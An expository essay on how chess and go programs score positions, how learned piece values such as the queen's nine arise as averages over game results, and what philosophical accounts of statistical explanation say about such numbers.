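# Explaining a Learned Evaluation That Only Reflects an Average of Past Games

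## How chess and go programs score a position

A chess program uses an evaluation function, which scores a position without playing the game out, to help choose its moves. The oldest evaluation functions mostly count material. A queen counts for nine pawns, a rook for five, and a bishop or knight for three, and other things being equal, the side with the larger total stands better. Chess players used similar values long before computers, and programs that adjust their values to the results of many games usually end up close to them.

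The queen's value of nine doesn't come from the rules of chess, which fix how a queen moves and when the game ends but don't assign values to pieces. Nine may just be the figure that fits the games people and programs have played, with nothing further to explain. Or it may follow from something deeper, such as the number of squares a queen attacks, in which case a good explanation would derive it. Researchers who study neural networks (programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted by training) disagree in much the same way about the regularities those networks learn. It helps to see how a chess program uses the nine and what has replaced it in the strongest programs.

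### Search, and why it has to stop somewhere

A chess program has to stop searching at some point and estimate the value of the position it has reached, because it can't follow every line to the end of the game. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, pointed out that every position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a draw with correct play. In principle, a machine could find out which by following every line to the end and working backwards. But a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about a thousand possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about $10^{120}$. At one variation per microsecond, a machine would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move. In Nim, a game of taking matches from piles, a short calculation on the sizes of the piles gives the exact answer, but nobody has such a formula for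 chess.

A chess program looks some number of moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and works back from those scores to choose a move. In Shannon's example White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine positions to score. Black will choose whichever reply is worst for White, so each White move is worth only the lowest of its three scores. The lowest scores are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. This is called minimax search, and a deeper search alternates between White's choice and Black's more times. Most chess engines use a refinement called alpha-beta search, which skips a line of play when the result of another line means it can't affect the choice.

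A material count is misleading halfway through an exchange. If White captures a queen and Black is about to recapture, White is nine pawns ahead for one move. Engines therefore follow captures until the position goes quiet (a "quiescence search") before applying the evaluation, so the queen's value of nine pawns applies to quiet positions.

### Shannon's formula

Shannon wrote down a crude evaluation function to show what one might look like:

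$$f = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P$$
$$\qquad -\,0.5\,(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + 0.1\,\Delta M + \dots$$

Each $\Delta$ means White's number minus Black's. The letters in the first line are the numbers of kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. $D$, $S$ and $I$ are the numbers of doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are all weaknesses, and $M$ is the number of legal moves a side has. The king's weight is 200 so that losing it outweighs everything else.

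In an example position, White has a king on g1, a queen on e2 and pawns on a2, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a rook on d8, a knight on f6 and pawns on e6, f7, g7 and h7. Neither side can win material with a capture. White's a-pawn is isolated because White has no pawn on the b-file to protect it, and neither side has doubled or backward pawns.

| Term | White | Black | Weight | Contribution |
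|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queens | 1 | 0 | 9 | +9 |
| Rooks | 0 | 1 | 5 | −5 |
| Bishops and knights | 0 | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| Pawns | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Isolated pawns | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Legal moves | 27 | 25 | 0.1 | +0.2 |
| Total | | | | +0.7 |

White is ahead by 0.7 pawns. If the queen were worth eight instead of nine, the same position would score −0.3, putting White behind. A small change in a piece value can therefore change which moves a program plays, including whether it heads for this position as White.

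Shannon's weights of 0.5 and 0.1 were his own rough estimates. The piece values, and maxims such as putting rooks on open files, were generalisations from many games that "only have a kind of statistical validity", and he expected that any of them could have counterexamples. He also suggested that a higher-level program could change the weights according to the results of games, which is roughly how later programs got their weights.

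Chess engines kept this form for decades while adding many more terms. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the 2016 version of Stockfish, a free and open-source engine, evaluates a position $s$. It multiplies each handcrafted feature in $\phi(s)$ by a weight in $w$ and adds the results: $v(s,w) = \phi(s)^{\top} w$. The excerpt of Stockfish code that Cafiero (2026) reproduces for students in *Chess* has separate terms for piece values, bonuses for particular pieces on particular squares, mobility, threats, passed pawns, space and the king. Because every term has a name, anyone who wanted to know why a position scored +0.7 could print a table of the terms, until neural networks replaced this kind of evaluation.

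### Stockfish: a small network and a very deep search

In August 2020 the Stockfish developers added a neural network evaluation called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), an idea that came from shogi programs. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the network takes basic inputs rather than expert-defined concepts, and that it was trained on the scores that moderately deep searches gave to millions of positions. The change raised Stockfish's rating by more than 80 points on the Elo scale, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score of a match between them.

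The design is mostly meant for speed. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) describes the version in use at the time, whose input is a list of 41,024 zeros and ones. Each entry stands for a certain piece on a certain square while the king is on a certain square. One entry is 1 for each piece on the board other than the kings, and the rest are 0. The first layer turns this list into 256 numbers. An ordinary move changes only two entries, one for the square the piece leaves and one for the square it reaches, so the program adjusts the existing 256 numbers instead of recomputing them. According to *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024), this incremental updating lets the engine score millions of positions during a search.

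According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, one evaluation takes less than a microsecond on an ordinary processor. The release notes for Stockfish 18 list a speed of over 500 million positions per second on the best hardware. Even at that speed, the search has to skip most moves. At a depth of 50 half-moves, version 15.1 followed on average about 1.5 of the 20 to 40 moves available in each position. As a result, according to the FAQ, the engine misses some short checkmates that plain minimax would find.

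The current version is Stockfish 19, which NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates to 5 September 2026. Its developers trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions. According to the Stockfish release notes, a strong network from a different engine, Leela Chess Zero, had rescored all of them. Stockfish's score for a position is therefore largely a fast approximation of Leela's.

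### AlphaZero, Leela and KataGo: a large network and a narrower search

Leela belongs to a family of programs that began with DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and go by playing against itself (self-play). These programs use a much larger network than Stockfish does and search far fewer positions. In 2017 AlphaZero searched about 80 thousand chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

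The network takes a position $s$ and returns two things, $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$, where $\theta$ stands for all its adjustable numbers. The policy head produces $\mathbf{p}$, a probability for each possible move. The value head produces $v$, an estimate of how the game will end:

$$v \approx \mathbb{E}[z \mid s], \qquad z = +1 \text{ for a win, } 0 \text{ for a draw, } -1 \text{ for a loss.}$$

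In this family of programs, the value head is the evaluation function. It outputs the expected result of the game and contains no separate number for what a queen is worth.

Both heads steer the search, which is Monte Carlo tree search rather than alpha-beta. The tree grows by one position at a time. Starting from the current position, the program walks down the tree and at each step takes the move $c$ for which this sum is largest, in the version that Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives for the go program KataGo:

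$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

$V(c)$ is the average value of the positions the search has already reached through that move, $P(c)$ is the policy head's probability for the move, and $N(c)$ is its number of visits. Suppose that out of 100 visits, move A has had 80, with an average value of 0.10 and a policy probability of 0.5, while move B has had 20, with an average value of 0.05 and a policy probability of 0.4. The sum is about 0.17 for A and 0.26 for B. The next visit goes to B, even though A has the higher average value, because B has had few visits relative to its policy probability. When the search ends, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

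Leela Chess Zero is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero for chess. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes its recent design, a network of 191 million parameters that takes each of the board's 64 squares as a separate input. Its value head gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. Leela's networks from before July 2019 instead gave a single expected score that counted a draw as half a win (LCZero, *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation*, 2020). Training fits the value head to the final results of self-play games and the policy head to the visit counts of the search, according to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), which builds on one of the released networks.

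The value head is good enough to play well with no more than one move of calculation, as Monroe and colleagues found when they let the network play without any search. It reached an Elo of 2374 when it chose the move its policy head rated highest, and 2466 when it scored the position after each legal move with the value head and chose the best. (Their scale is anchored to ratings from an earlier study, so these figures aren't directly comparable with human ones.) With search added, Leela beat Stockfish in the final of the TCEC Cup 11, a 32-engine knockout.

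Unlike chess, Go has no piece values, because all its stones are alike. KataGo's value head predicts who will win, and Wu added outputs that predict the final score difference and which player will own each point of the board at the end. He added them because the result of a game is a single noisy bit, which doesn't indicate which part of the board the network misjudged. The ownership output gives an error for each point. It also accompanies KataGo's estimate with a map of the board, which chess networks don't have.

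### Centipawns and win probability

Chess engines report their scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so the +0.7 from Shannon's formula would appear as +70. In that formula, 100 centipawns equal the value of one pawn. That stopped being true in Stockfish when it adopted a neural network, because nothing in the network's arithmetic has to equal the value of a pawn. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022) records a new definition of the unit. Since November 2022, an advantage of 100 centipawns has meant that Stockfish would have a 50% chance of winning from that position against itself at one particular slow time control. Most of the other games would be draws. A score of 0.0 means that winning and losing are equally likely, and that almost every game would be a draw.

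Because draws are so common, it is often easier to work with the expected score, $E = \Pr(\text{win}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(\text{draw})$. AlphaZero's $v$ is the same quantity on a different scale, $v = 2E - 1$. The usual link between a centipawn score $x$ and the expected score is an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve:

$$E(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-kx}}$$

The constant $k$ sets how steep the curve is. The chess site Lichess uses $k = 0.00368208$, according to site documentation quoted in the forum thread *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?* With this value, a level position gives 50%, +100 gives 59%, +300 gives 75%, +900 gives 96.5% and +1000 gives 97.5%. An extra pawn therefore adds nine percentage points in a level game and about one when the player is already a queen ahead. Counting a queen as nine pawns applies to centipawn scores, before the curve converts them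 to percentages.

Stockfish's own curve is steeper, with an expected score against itself of about 75% at +100, where the Lichess formula gives 59%. They can differ because a win probability depends on who is playing and how fast. According to the FAQ, a player with a negative evaluation could still win against a weak opponent.

According to course slides from the University at Buffalo, an engine doesn't have to respect the logistic relationship, since it can rescale its scores in any way that preserves the order of the moves. This is clearly right for minimax, which takes the highest and lowest scores and so depends only on their order. Stretching the whole scale of Shannon's formula would leave every move unchanged, but changing only the nine inside the sum would change some moves. Rescaling can affect Monte Carlo tree search even when it preserves order, because the search averages values,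 and averages depend on the scale.

### Looking inside the network

A network with 191 million parameters can't be read line by line like a sum of named terms. Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained network turns its input into its output, ideally down to the algorithm each layer carries out. One of its tools is the probe, a small model that researchers train to read a given concept from a network's internal activity. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained probes for concepts ranging from the presence of a passed pawn to a full evaluation of the position. They warn that a successful probe shows that the concept correlates with the activity, but not whether the network uses the concept. A feature is a direction or unit inside a network that responds to one recognisable property of the input. Monroe and colleagues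 found many features in a sister network that predicts human moves, including some that respond to forks and pins and are most active on the squares involved.

Researchers can test whether part of a network matters through ablation, which means removing the part, often by setting its output to zero, and seeing what changes. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes an example from earlier work on look-ahead, a network's internal use of future moves within a single pass. Erik Jenner and colleagues cut only a single link in a Leela network, which carried information between the squares where the first and third moves of a winning line land. The odds the network gave to the correct first move fell sharply.

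## What a learned piece value is an average of

AlphaZero's value head starts from random numbers and learns from the final results $z$ of self-play games, without being given any piece values. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) gives the training penalty on the network's output $v$ as the squared error $(z-v)^2$. The choice of penalty determines what $v$ estimates.

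### The expected result of one position

Suppose one position came up in 100 games, and the player to move won 55, drew 25 and lost 20. Predicting the most common result, +1, gives an average squared error of 1.05. Predicting 0.35 gives 0.63, the lowest error possible, and 0.35 is the mean result of the 100 games. The mean always wins, because the error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(z-v)^2 \mid s] = \mathrm{Var}(z \mid s) + \left(\mathbb{E}[z \mid s] - v\right)^2$$

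The first part is the variance of the results, which doesn't depend on $v$. The second part is zero when $v = \mathbb{E}[z \mid s]$, so training pushes the value head towards the expected result. An absolute error would push it towards the median, which is +1 in this example.

The expectation is an average over games between particular players. If both sides played perfectly, the result of any position would be fixed and $\mathbb{E}[z \mid s]$ could only be +1, 0 or −1. A figure like 0.35 arises because the program varies its moves and sometimes makes mistakes, so the figure describes how one version of AlphaZero performs against itself.

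Most positions past the opening occur only once, so each has a single result. The network can estimate an average only because it uses the same adjustable numbers for every position, which lets the result from one position affect its estimates for similar ones. Successive positions in a go game differ by one stone and share the same result, so a network can also reduce its error by memorising who won each game. According to the walkthrough *AlphaGo*, when DeepMind trained its earlier go program, AlphaGo, on many positions from each game, the network overfitted badly, meaning that it did much worse on new games than on those it had trained on. DeepMind then generated 30 million separate self-play games and took one position from each. Later work, described in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), avoided the problem by combining the policy and value networks and giving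 the value error a low weight.

The slides *Article Overview Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks* call AlphaGo's value network a "double approximation". The network approximates the results of one particular way of playing, and those results approximate the results of perfect play.

### Six weights for every position

A piece value has to cover far more than one position. To estimate piece values from AlphaZero's games, Tomašev and colleagues replaced the network with a formula that looks only at piece counts:

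$$g_w(s) = \tanh(w^{\top} d)$$

Here $d$ holds the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, and a constant, so $w$ has six weights. $\tanh$ is the logistic curve rescaled to run from −1 to +1.

This formula gives the same score to any two positions with the same piece differences. The best it could do for a given $d$ is the average over all of them:

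$$\mathbb{E}[z \mid d] = \sum_s P(s \mid d)\;\mathbb{E}[z \mid s]$$

A position where White is a knight up but about to be checkmated goes into the same average as one where White is safely a knight up. The factor $P(s \mid d)$ is how often position $s$ occurs among positions with the same differences $d$, and it depends on who is playing and which positions the analyst keeps. With perfect players, the learned value would no longer average over results, but it would still average over positions.

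Six weights can't match every one of these averages either, since there are many more combinations of pieces than weights. Logistic regression, the usual way of fitting piece values, chooses the weights that make the recorded results most probable. Write $R_i$ for White's result in game $i$ (1, ½ or 0), $p_i$ for the prediction and $\Delta N_i$ for White's lead in knights. At the best fit,

$$\sum_i \Delta N_i\,(R_i - p_i) = 0$$

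and the same holds for each of the other pieces. If neither side is ever more than one knight ahead, this means that the side with the extra knight scores, on average, exactly what the formula predicts. The prediction can still be too high in half of those positions and too low in the rest.

### A worked example

In an invented collection of games between strong players, the side a pawn up scores 60% and the side a knight up scores 77%, with everything else equal. The logistic curve turns a sum of weights into an expected score $E$, so its inverse, the log-odds $\ln\frac{E}{1-E}$, turns these scores back into weights.

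| Players | Score a pawn up | Log-odds | Score a knight up | Log-odds | Knight in pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 60% | 0.405 | 77% | 1.208 | 2.98 |
| Weaker | 53% | 0.120 | 60% | 0.405 | 3.4 |

The weaker players waste more of their advantages, so the log-odds for a pawn and for a knight are both smaller. The pawn's shrink proportionally more, so the knight's learned value in pawns is higher, even though the rules are the same.

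Because the weights add, the formula also predicts a score for the stronger players when one side is a pawn and a knight up. The log-odds are 0.405 + 1.208 = 1.613, which corresponds to a score of 83%. If the actual score were 88%, the fit would have to move the pawn and knight weights away from these values to reduce the overall error.

If a score of $p$ comes from $n$ games with no draws, the standard error of its log-odds is $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. For 10,000 games, that is about 0.02 for each entry in the table. The knight's value is then 2.98 ± 0.16 pawns for the stronger players and 3.4 ± 0.6 for the weaker ones, where ± gives one standard error. So 10,000 games per entry wouldn't be enough to tell the two groups apart. A million games per entry would cut the errors to a tenth and make the difference clear.

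### How engine builders fit the weights

Programmers were fitting evaluation weights to experience long before neural networks became the usual method. In 1959 Samuel described a checkers program that started with a list of features whose signs and relative weights were "unknown and unspecified". After 8 to 10 hours of machine play, it could play better than the person who wrote it. In his second paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel replaced the weighted sum with "signature tables", which look up a value for a combination of features, and judged them much superior. Unlike a weighted sum, a table can give a feature different values depending on what else is on the board.

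Buro introduced logistic regression to game programs in *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions*, where it produced a stronger Othello program than two other statistical methods did. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Automated Tuning* traces its later use through several chess engines to Texel, whose author, Peter Österlund, made it popular in 2014.

The account by Österlund, in *Texel's Tuning Method*, begins with 64,000 fast games between recent versions of the engine. They yield about 8.8 million positions, after removing opening-book positions and those where the engine had already found a forced mate. For each position the engine runs a quiescence search to get a score $q_i$ in centipawns, and the method measures how badly the scores predict the results:

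$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(R_i - \frac{1}{1+10^{-K q_i/400}}\right)^2$$

The constant $K$ is set once, to suit the engine's existing evaluation. The program then adds 1 to a parameter and keeps the change if $E$ falls. If $E$ doesn't fall, the program tries subtracting 1 instead. It repeats this for all the parameters (around 400 in Texel) until no single step lowers $E$, which usually takes less than six hours. Österlund guessed that tuning the parameters by playing new games would take at least ten years.

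Tuning the weights this way added about 100 Elo to Texel. The largest single gain, 39 points, came from including positions where the quiescence score disagreed strongly with the full search. Österlund had been leaving them out because they looked like noise. Including them probably helped because the engine has to score such positions all the time when it plays.

Some of the fitted numbers look absurd. Texel's tuning gave a white queen on b7 or g7 in the middlegame a penalty of 128 centipawns. Österlund hadn't investigated, but suspected that a queen on b7 has nearly always just taken a "poisoned pawn" and is about to give the material back. If so, the penalty is right on average but badly wrong for a queen that went to b7 for some other reason.

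He worried more that a feature can correlate with winning without helping to cause it. The engine's own weaknesses also affect the learned values. An engine that doesn't know how to checkmate with a bishop and knight against a lone king will draw those endings, and tuning on its games will push the score for those endings towards a draw, even though good players win them.

Stockfish's developers fit their scale to results as a separate step, using a model of the engine's games against itself. In Stockfish's *WDL model*, a score of 100 centipawns means a 50% chance of winning at move 32. The move is specified because the win probability depends on the move number as well as the score. The developers expect the curves behind the scale to shift as engines get stronger.

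### The choice of games and positions

Learned piece values depend heavily on which positions are used to fit them, as the largest recent fit to human games shows. Pav (2025), in *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants*, used one position from each of about four million Lichess games. A stronger player is more likely to win and also more likely to be ahead in material, so a regression that ignored skill would attribute some of the effect of skill to the pieces. Pav therefore included the difference in the players' ratings and corrected for noise in the ratings.

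With every position included, a knight is worth 2.4 pawns, a bishop 2.8, a rook 4.1 and a queen 8.0. Leaving out positions where the next move is a capture raises these values to 2.9, 3.2, 4.6 and 9.6. Many of the excluded positions were probably halfway through an exchange.

This makes the usual margins of error misleading. In the filtered sample, the 95% interval for the queen's weight runs from 645 to 653 Elo points on Pav's scale. Without the filter, the weight is 479. The interval accounts for chance in which games were sampled, but not for the choice of which positions to count, which is why Pav stopped reporting intervals.

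Pav's filter and Österlund's decision to put the noisy positions back suit different uses. A player who wants to know what a queen is worth once the captures are over should average over quiet positions, but Texel's numbers have to work wherever its quiescence search produces a score.

The stage of the game matters even more. In Pav's data, a queen is worth about 16.5 ordinary pawns (passed pawns get a separate bonus) between half-moves 10 and 20, and about 8.5 between half-moves 90 and 100. The ratio falls because the pawn's weight quadruples over that period while the queen's only doubles.

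Since piece values are ratios, a change in the pawn's value can look like a change in the value of every other piece. Gupta, Gupta and Grattoni, in *Determining Chess Piece Values Using Machine Learning*, fitted values to the final positions of Lichess games at different speeds. Setting the knight at 3, they found the queen worth 9.6 in bullet games, the fastest kind, and 9.0 in classical games, and concluded that queens matter more in fast chess. But measured in pawns, the same coefficients show the opposite, with the queen worth 5.7 in bullet and 6.5 in classical.

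### Changing the rules

Tomašev and colleagues trained AlphaZero from scratch on ordinary chess and on nine altered versions, then fitted the six weights to 10,000 fast self-play games for each. Some of the results, in pawns:

| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
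| Pawns can move back one square | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Pawns can always advance two squares | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns can also move sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

AlphaZero learned without human games, yet the fitted values for ordinary chess are close to the traditional 3, 3, 5 and 9. When pawns can move sideways, every other piece is worth 38% to 47% fewer pawns. The simplest explanation is that the pawn becomes much stronger while the other pieces change less. The authors warn against treating the figures as a gold standard, because AlphaZero's games are longer and less varied than human ones.

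In antichess, a player wins by losing all their pieces or running out of moves. In Pav's figures for this game, every piece except the king has a negative weight on average, and the king's weight is close to zero. The fitting method is the same as for ordinary chess, so the change of sign comes from the games.

### The rest of the board

A single number for the knight also hides how much one knight differs from another. Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, measured the difference by taking pieces off the board one at a time. The value of piece $x$ in position $P$ is the change in the engine's score when it disappears:

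$$v_x = \mathrm{score}(P) - \mathrm{score}(P \setminus x)$$

They used Stockfish 17 to compute about 12 million of these values from grandmaster games played in 2023, then trained small networks to predict them. Networks that received only a piece's type, colour and square were wrong by 78 centipawns on average, and making them larger didn't help. There are only about 600 possible inputs, so the 78 centipawns are roughly the average error from giving the same value to every piece of the same type and colour on the same square, such as every black bishop on g7. Nearly 60% of the pieces in the data are pawns, and the error for more valuable pieces is probably higher.

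Adding a description of the whole board cut the error to 65 centipawns. In the paper's two example positions, the simpler networks valued a black bishop on g7 at 539 centipawns. The fuller network valued it at 453 when it was shut in behind White's pawns and at 950 when it was helping an attack. The fuller network is still far from exact, partly because it fits its training games better than new ones, and its board description omits whose move it is.

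Tang and colleagues also reduced their data to a single set of piece values by taking medians. The table compares these values with the other fits for ordinary chess, including one from the Lichess blog post *Finding the value of pieces*, which used 100,000 positions from engine games.

| Fit | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pav, human games, no capture next | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 9.6 |
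| *Finding the value of pieces*, engine games | 3.16 | 3.28 | 4.93 | 9.82 |
| Tomašev and colleagues, AlphaZero self-play | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Pav, Stockfish games with pieces removed at the start | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| Tang and colleagues, Stockfish scores with a piece removed | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.77 | 5.14 |

The queen is worth only about five pawns in the last two rows. Both rows come from removing a piece, whereas the other three come from games in which one side fell behind during play. Tang and colleagues suspect that Stockfish's link to win probabilities is responsible, since a side that has already lost a knight's worth of material has little chance of winning left to lose. But a fixed change of unit would scale the pawn and the queen equally and leave their ratio unchanged. Pav's row also counts against this explanation, because it comes from the log-odds of actual results,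 which already allow for scores levelling off near 100%. Pav has no explanation for the low values.

The same data show how far Stockfish's centipawn has drifted from the pawn. Removing one pawn typically changes the score by about 150 centipawns.

### When a weight only reflects an average

A fitted weight reflects only an average if its value depends on nothing about the game except the features and results of some collection of positions. For piece values, the features are the piece counts. If two games with quite different rules produced the same table of piece counts and results, the fit would give them the same weights. The rules of chess may still explain why the table looks the way it does, but the fit uses only the table.

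The ratios between such weights are not arbitrary, and Tomašev and colleagues could shift them by changing how a pawn moves. Only the overall scale is arbitrary, since doubling all of Texel's weights and halving $K$ would leave every prediction the same.

A learned evaluation can also fail by memorising games, as AlphaGo's first value network did. It had enough adjustable numbers to store the results of particular games, so it predicted new games less accurately. Six weights fitted to 10,000 games cannot store individual results, so they can only capture what many games have in common.

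A learned weight can be true as an average without being true of a particular position. *Comments on piece values*, a follow-up post, points out that a coefficient measures how much a piece adds to the prediction of the result, not what the piece is worth in a given position. For example, it can be exactly right that the side a knight up scored 77% in these games, but wrong to expect 77% for White in a position where White is a knight up and about to be checkmated.

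## Four questions one can ask about a learned number

Someone who asks why a chess program values a queen at nine pawns could be asking at least four questions: what the number does in the program (the role question), how training produced it (the training question), why the regularity behind it holds in chess (the game question), and why a program that uses it plays well (the play question). Some of the disagreement about whether learned numbers need explaining comes from people answering different questions.

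### The four questions for the queen

The role question has a complete answer for Shannon's formula, where the nine's only role is as the weight on White's lead in queens.

The training question doesn't arise for Shannon, who took the queen's value of nine from chess players. If an engine's author tunes that value by Österlund's method, the answer to the question is the list of steps the tuner took. Anyone with the games and the starting values could rerun those steps and get the same number.

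The game question is about chess and the people or programs that play it. A side that is a queen up wins far more often than a side that is a pawn up, and some likely reasons are easy to find. A queen can attack two undefended pieces at once, and the opponent usually has time to save only one. A king and queen can force checkmate against a lone king within ten moves, while a king and knight can't checkmate a lone king. These facts make the queen's high value unsurprising, but they don't explain why it is worth nine pawns rather than seven.

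The play question concerns a program's choice of moves, which a piece value affects only when it changes which position scores higher. In the values fitted to AlphaZero's games, two rooks are worth 11.3 pawns and a queen 9.5, so a program that counted only material with these values would give up its queen for two rooks. In Pav's values for quiet positions from human games, two rooks are worth 9.2 and a queen 9.6, so a program that used those values would refuse that trade. Both sets summarise real games, but neither fit shows which program would play better. The queen's weight is an average, so it could be about right overall and wrong for this trade. A match between the two programs would show which values work better, but it would not explain why.

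### Answering one question and not the others

Antichess, where a player wins by losing all their pieces, shows how the training question differs from the game question. A complete record of Pav's fitting would show which game results made nearly every weight negative. But a reader who didn't know the rules still wouldn't know why players with more pieces kept losing.

Texel's penalty for a white queen on b7 illustrates the difference between the game question and the play question. If Österlund's guess about poisoned pawns is right, it fully explains why queens on b7 do badly, but it doesn't show that the penalty helps the engine. Texel's 100 Elo gain doesn't show this either, because it came from tuning all the weights together.

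In a large network, even the question of a number's role is hard to answer. The queen's value of 9.5 has no role in AlphaZero, because it comes from the formula that Tomašev and colleagues fitted to AlphaZero's games afterwards. No regression on the results of those games can determine whether something inside the network functions as a piece value.

### The argument that the statistic is enough

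Someone who thinks there is nothing left to explain could argue like this:

1. The queen's weight has no recorded ground except its fit. The program stores the number, the tuning run stores the games and the errors, and neither contains another reason for nine.
2. An explanation of a program may cite only the program and its training.
3. So the whole explanation of the nine is that nine fits the games best.

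Interpretability researchers have a similar dispute about language models, which learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

The first premise is true of a six-weight formula but not of every learned evaluation. Stockfish's current network was trained largely on Leela's scores, and only indirectly on the results of games. A large network might also calculate how much a queen matters in a position from other things it has computed, such as which squares are under attack. The program would then contain a further reason for how it treats queens, and researchers would have to look inside to find it.

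Even where the premise is true, it covers only what the program and the tuning run record. January is cold for a reason, even though a weather station's records don't contain it. The queen's value fell sharply when Tomašev and colleagues let pawns move sideways, which is good evidence that it also depends on something beyond the record.

There is a good reason for the second premise. An analyst who says that an engine values its queen because queens are good at attacking kings may be crediting the engine with a reason it doesn't contain. But the premise allows more than the argument needs. AlphaZero's training included the rules of chess, in the form of code that generated the legal moves and recognised checkmate. An explanation that can cite the training can therefore also cite the rules and anything that follows from them.

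To exclude the rules, the premise would have to allow the results of the games but not the process that produced them. The fact that the rules affect the weight only through the table of piece counts and results doesn't justify this, because every chain of causes works through intermediate steps. The weather makes no further difference to a thermometer's reading once the height of the mercury is fixed, but the reading is still low because it is cold outside.

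The argument answers the training question for a simple fit, since the fitting ended at nine because nine fits best. It doesn't answer the game question of why players with an extra queen win human games, because that depends on the rules of chess and how people play, whether or not chess programs exist.

### What a statistic can explain

The argument also assumes that citing a statistic can explain something, which philosophers of science dispute. Carl Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), distinguished three basic types of explanation. A deductive-nomological explanation deduces an event from laws and circumstances. An inductive-statistical explanation uses a law that only makes the event very probable. For example, White won because White was a queen up, and players who are a queen up nearly always win. A deductive-statistical explanation deduces one statistical regularity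 from more general ones.

Further facts about a case can undermine an inductive-statistical explanation of it. Players who are a queen up nearly always win, but those who are also about to be checkmated nearly always lose. Both generalisations are true, but they predict opposite results for the same game. Hempel therefore required an explanation to use the most specific relevant information available. In chess the whole board is always available, so his requirement would rarely let anyone explain a result by piece counts alone.

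The game question is about a regularity over many games, and none of the four questions is about a win in a single game. The type of explanation that fits the game question is therefore deductive-statistical. It would start from the rules and a description of how the players choose their moves, and deduce how often the side with the extra queen wins.

Wesley Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, rejected the idea that an explanation has to make its event probable. A man who takes birth control pills is very unlikely to become pregnant, but the pills don't explain why he doesn't. What matters for Salmon is statistical relevance, meaning that a factor $X$ helps to explain an outcome $Y$ only if it changes the probability:

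$$P(Y \mid X) \neq P(Y)$$

Of these accounts, this one is the most favorable to the argument that the statistic is enough. A fitted weight measures something close to statistical relevance, namely how much an extra queen changes the predicted result when the other piece counts stay the same.

Salmon required the analyst to keep dividing the cases until no further factor changes the probability. In chess, this means dividing positions by king safety, pawn structure and everything else that matters. The positions in each final group share the same expected result, and the groups needn't correspond to piece counts. Once the analyst has separated queens on b7 that took a poisoned pawn from those that didn't, the square itself may be irrelevant.

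Stopping earlier can still be reasonable. *Drift and Statistically Abstractive Explanation*, a paper about evolutionary biology, defends explanations that deliberately leave out relevant factors because they don't belong to the project at hand. The resulting uncertainty comes from the omission, so treating it as a force in its own right would be a mistake. Similarly, much of the spread in results among positions where White is a knight up comes from ignoring the rest of the board.

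Salmon later joined the philosophers who hold that explanations must identify causes and mechanisms. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Because Without Cause* describes this as the received view of the past three decades. For the queen, a mechanism would be an account of how the extra piece leads to a win, through double attacks, further gains of material and finally checkmate. That would answer the game question. An account of how the program gets from the board to the score would also describe a mechanism, but it would answer the role question. A request for "the mechanism" could therefore mean either one.

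James Woodward (2025), in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*, goes further than Salmon did. Quantum mechanics explains why a radium atom has a certain probability of decaying in the next hour, but Woodward thinks that this probability, however high, doesn't explain why a particular atom decayed, or why most of the atoms in a sample did, since even that was only probable. For him, an explanation must show how the outcome would have differed if something else had been different. A theory of radium does this for the probability of decay but not for the single atom, which might have decayed or not at almost any probability.

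Piece values do well on this test as long as it's clear what is being explained. Changing how pawns move changes the queen's value, so the rules help explain that value when we ask the game question. Leaving out positions where a capture comes next also changes it, so the choice of positions helps explain it when we ask the training question. But the learned average can't explain why White won a particular game.

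### Lange's purely statistical explanations

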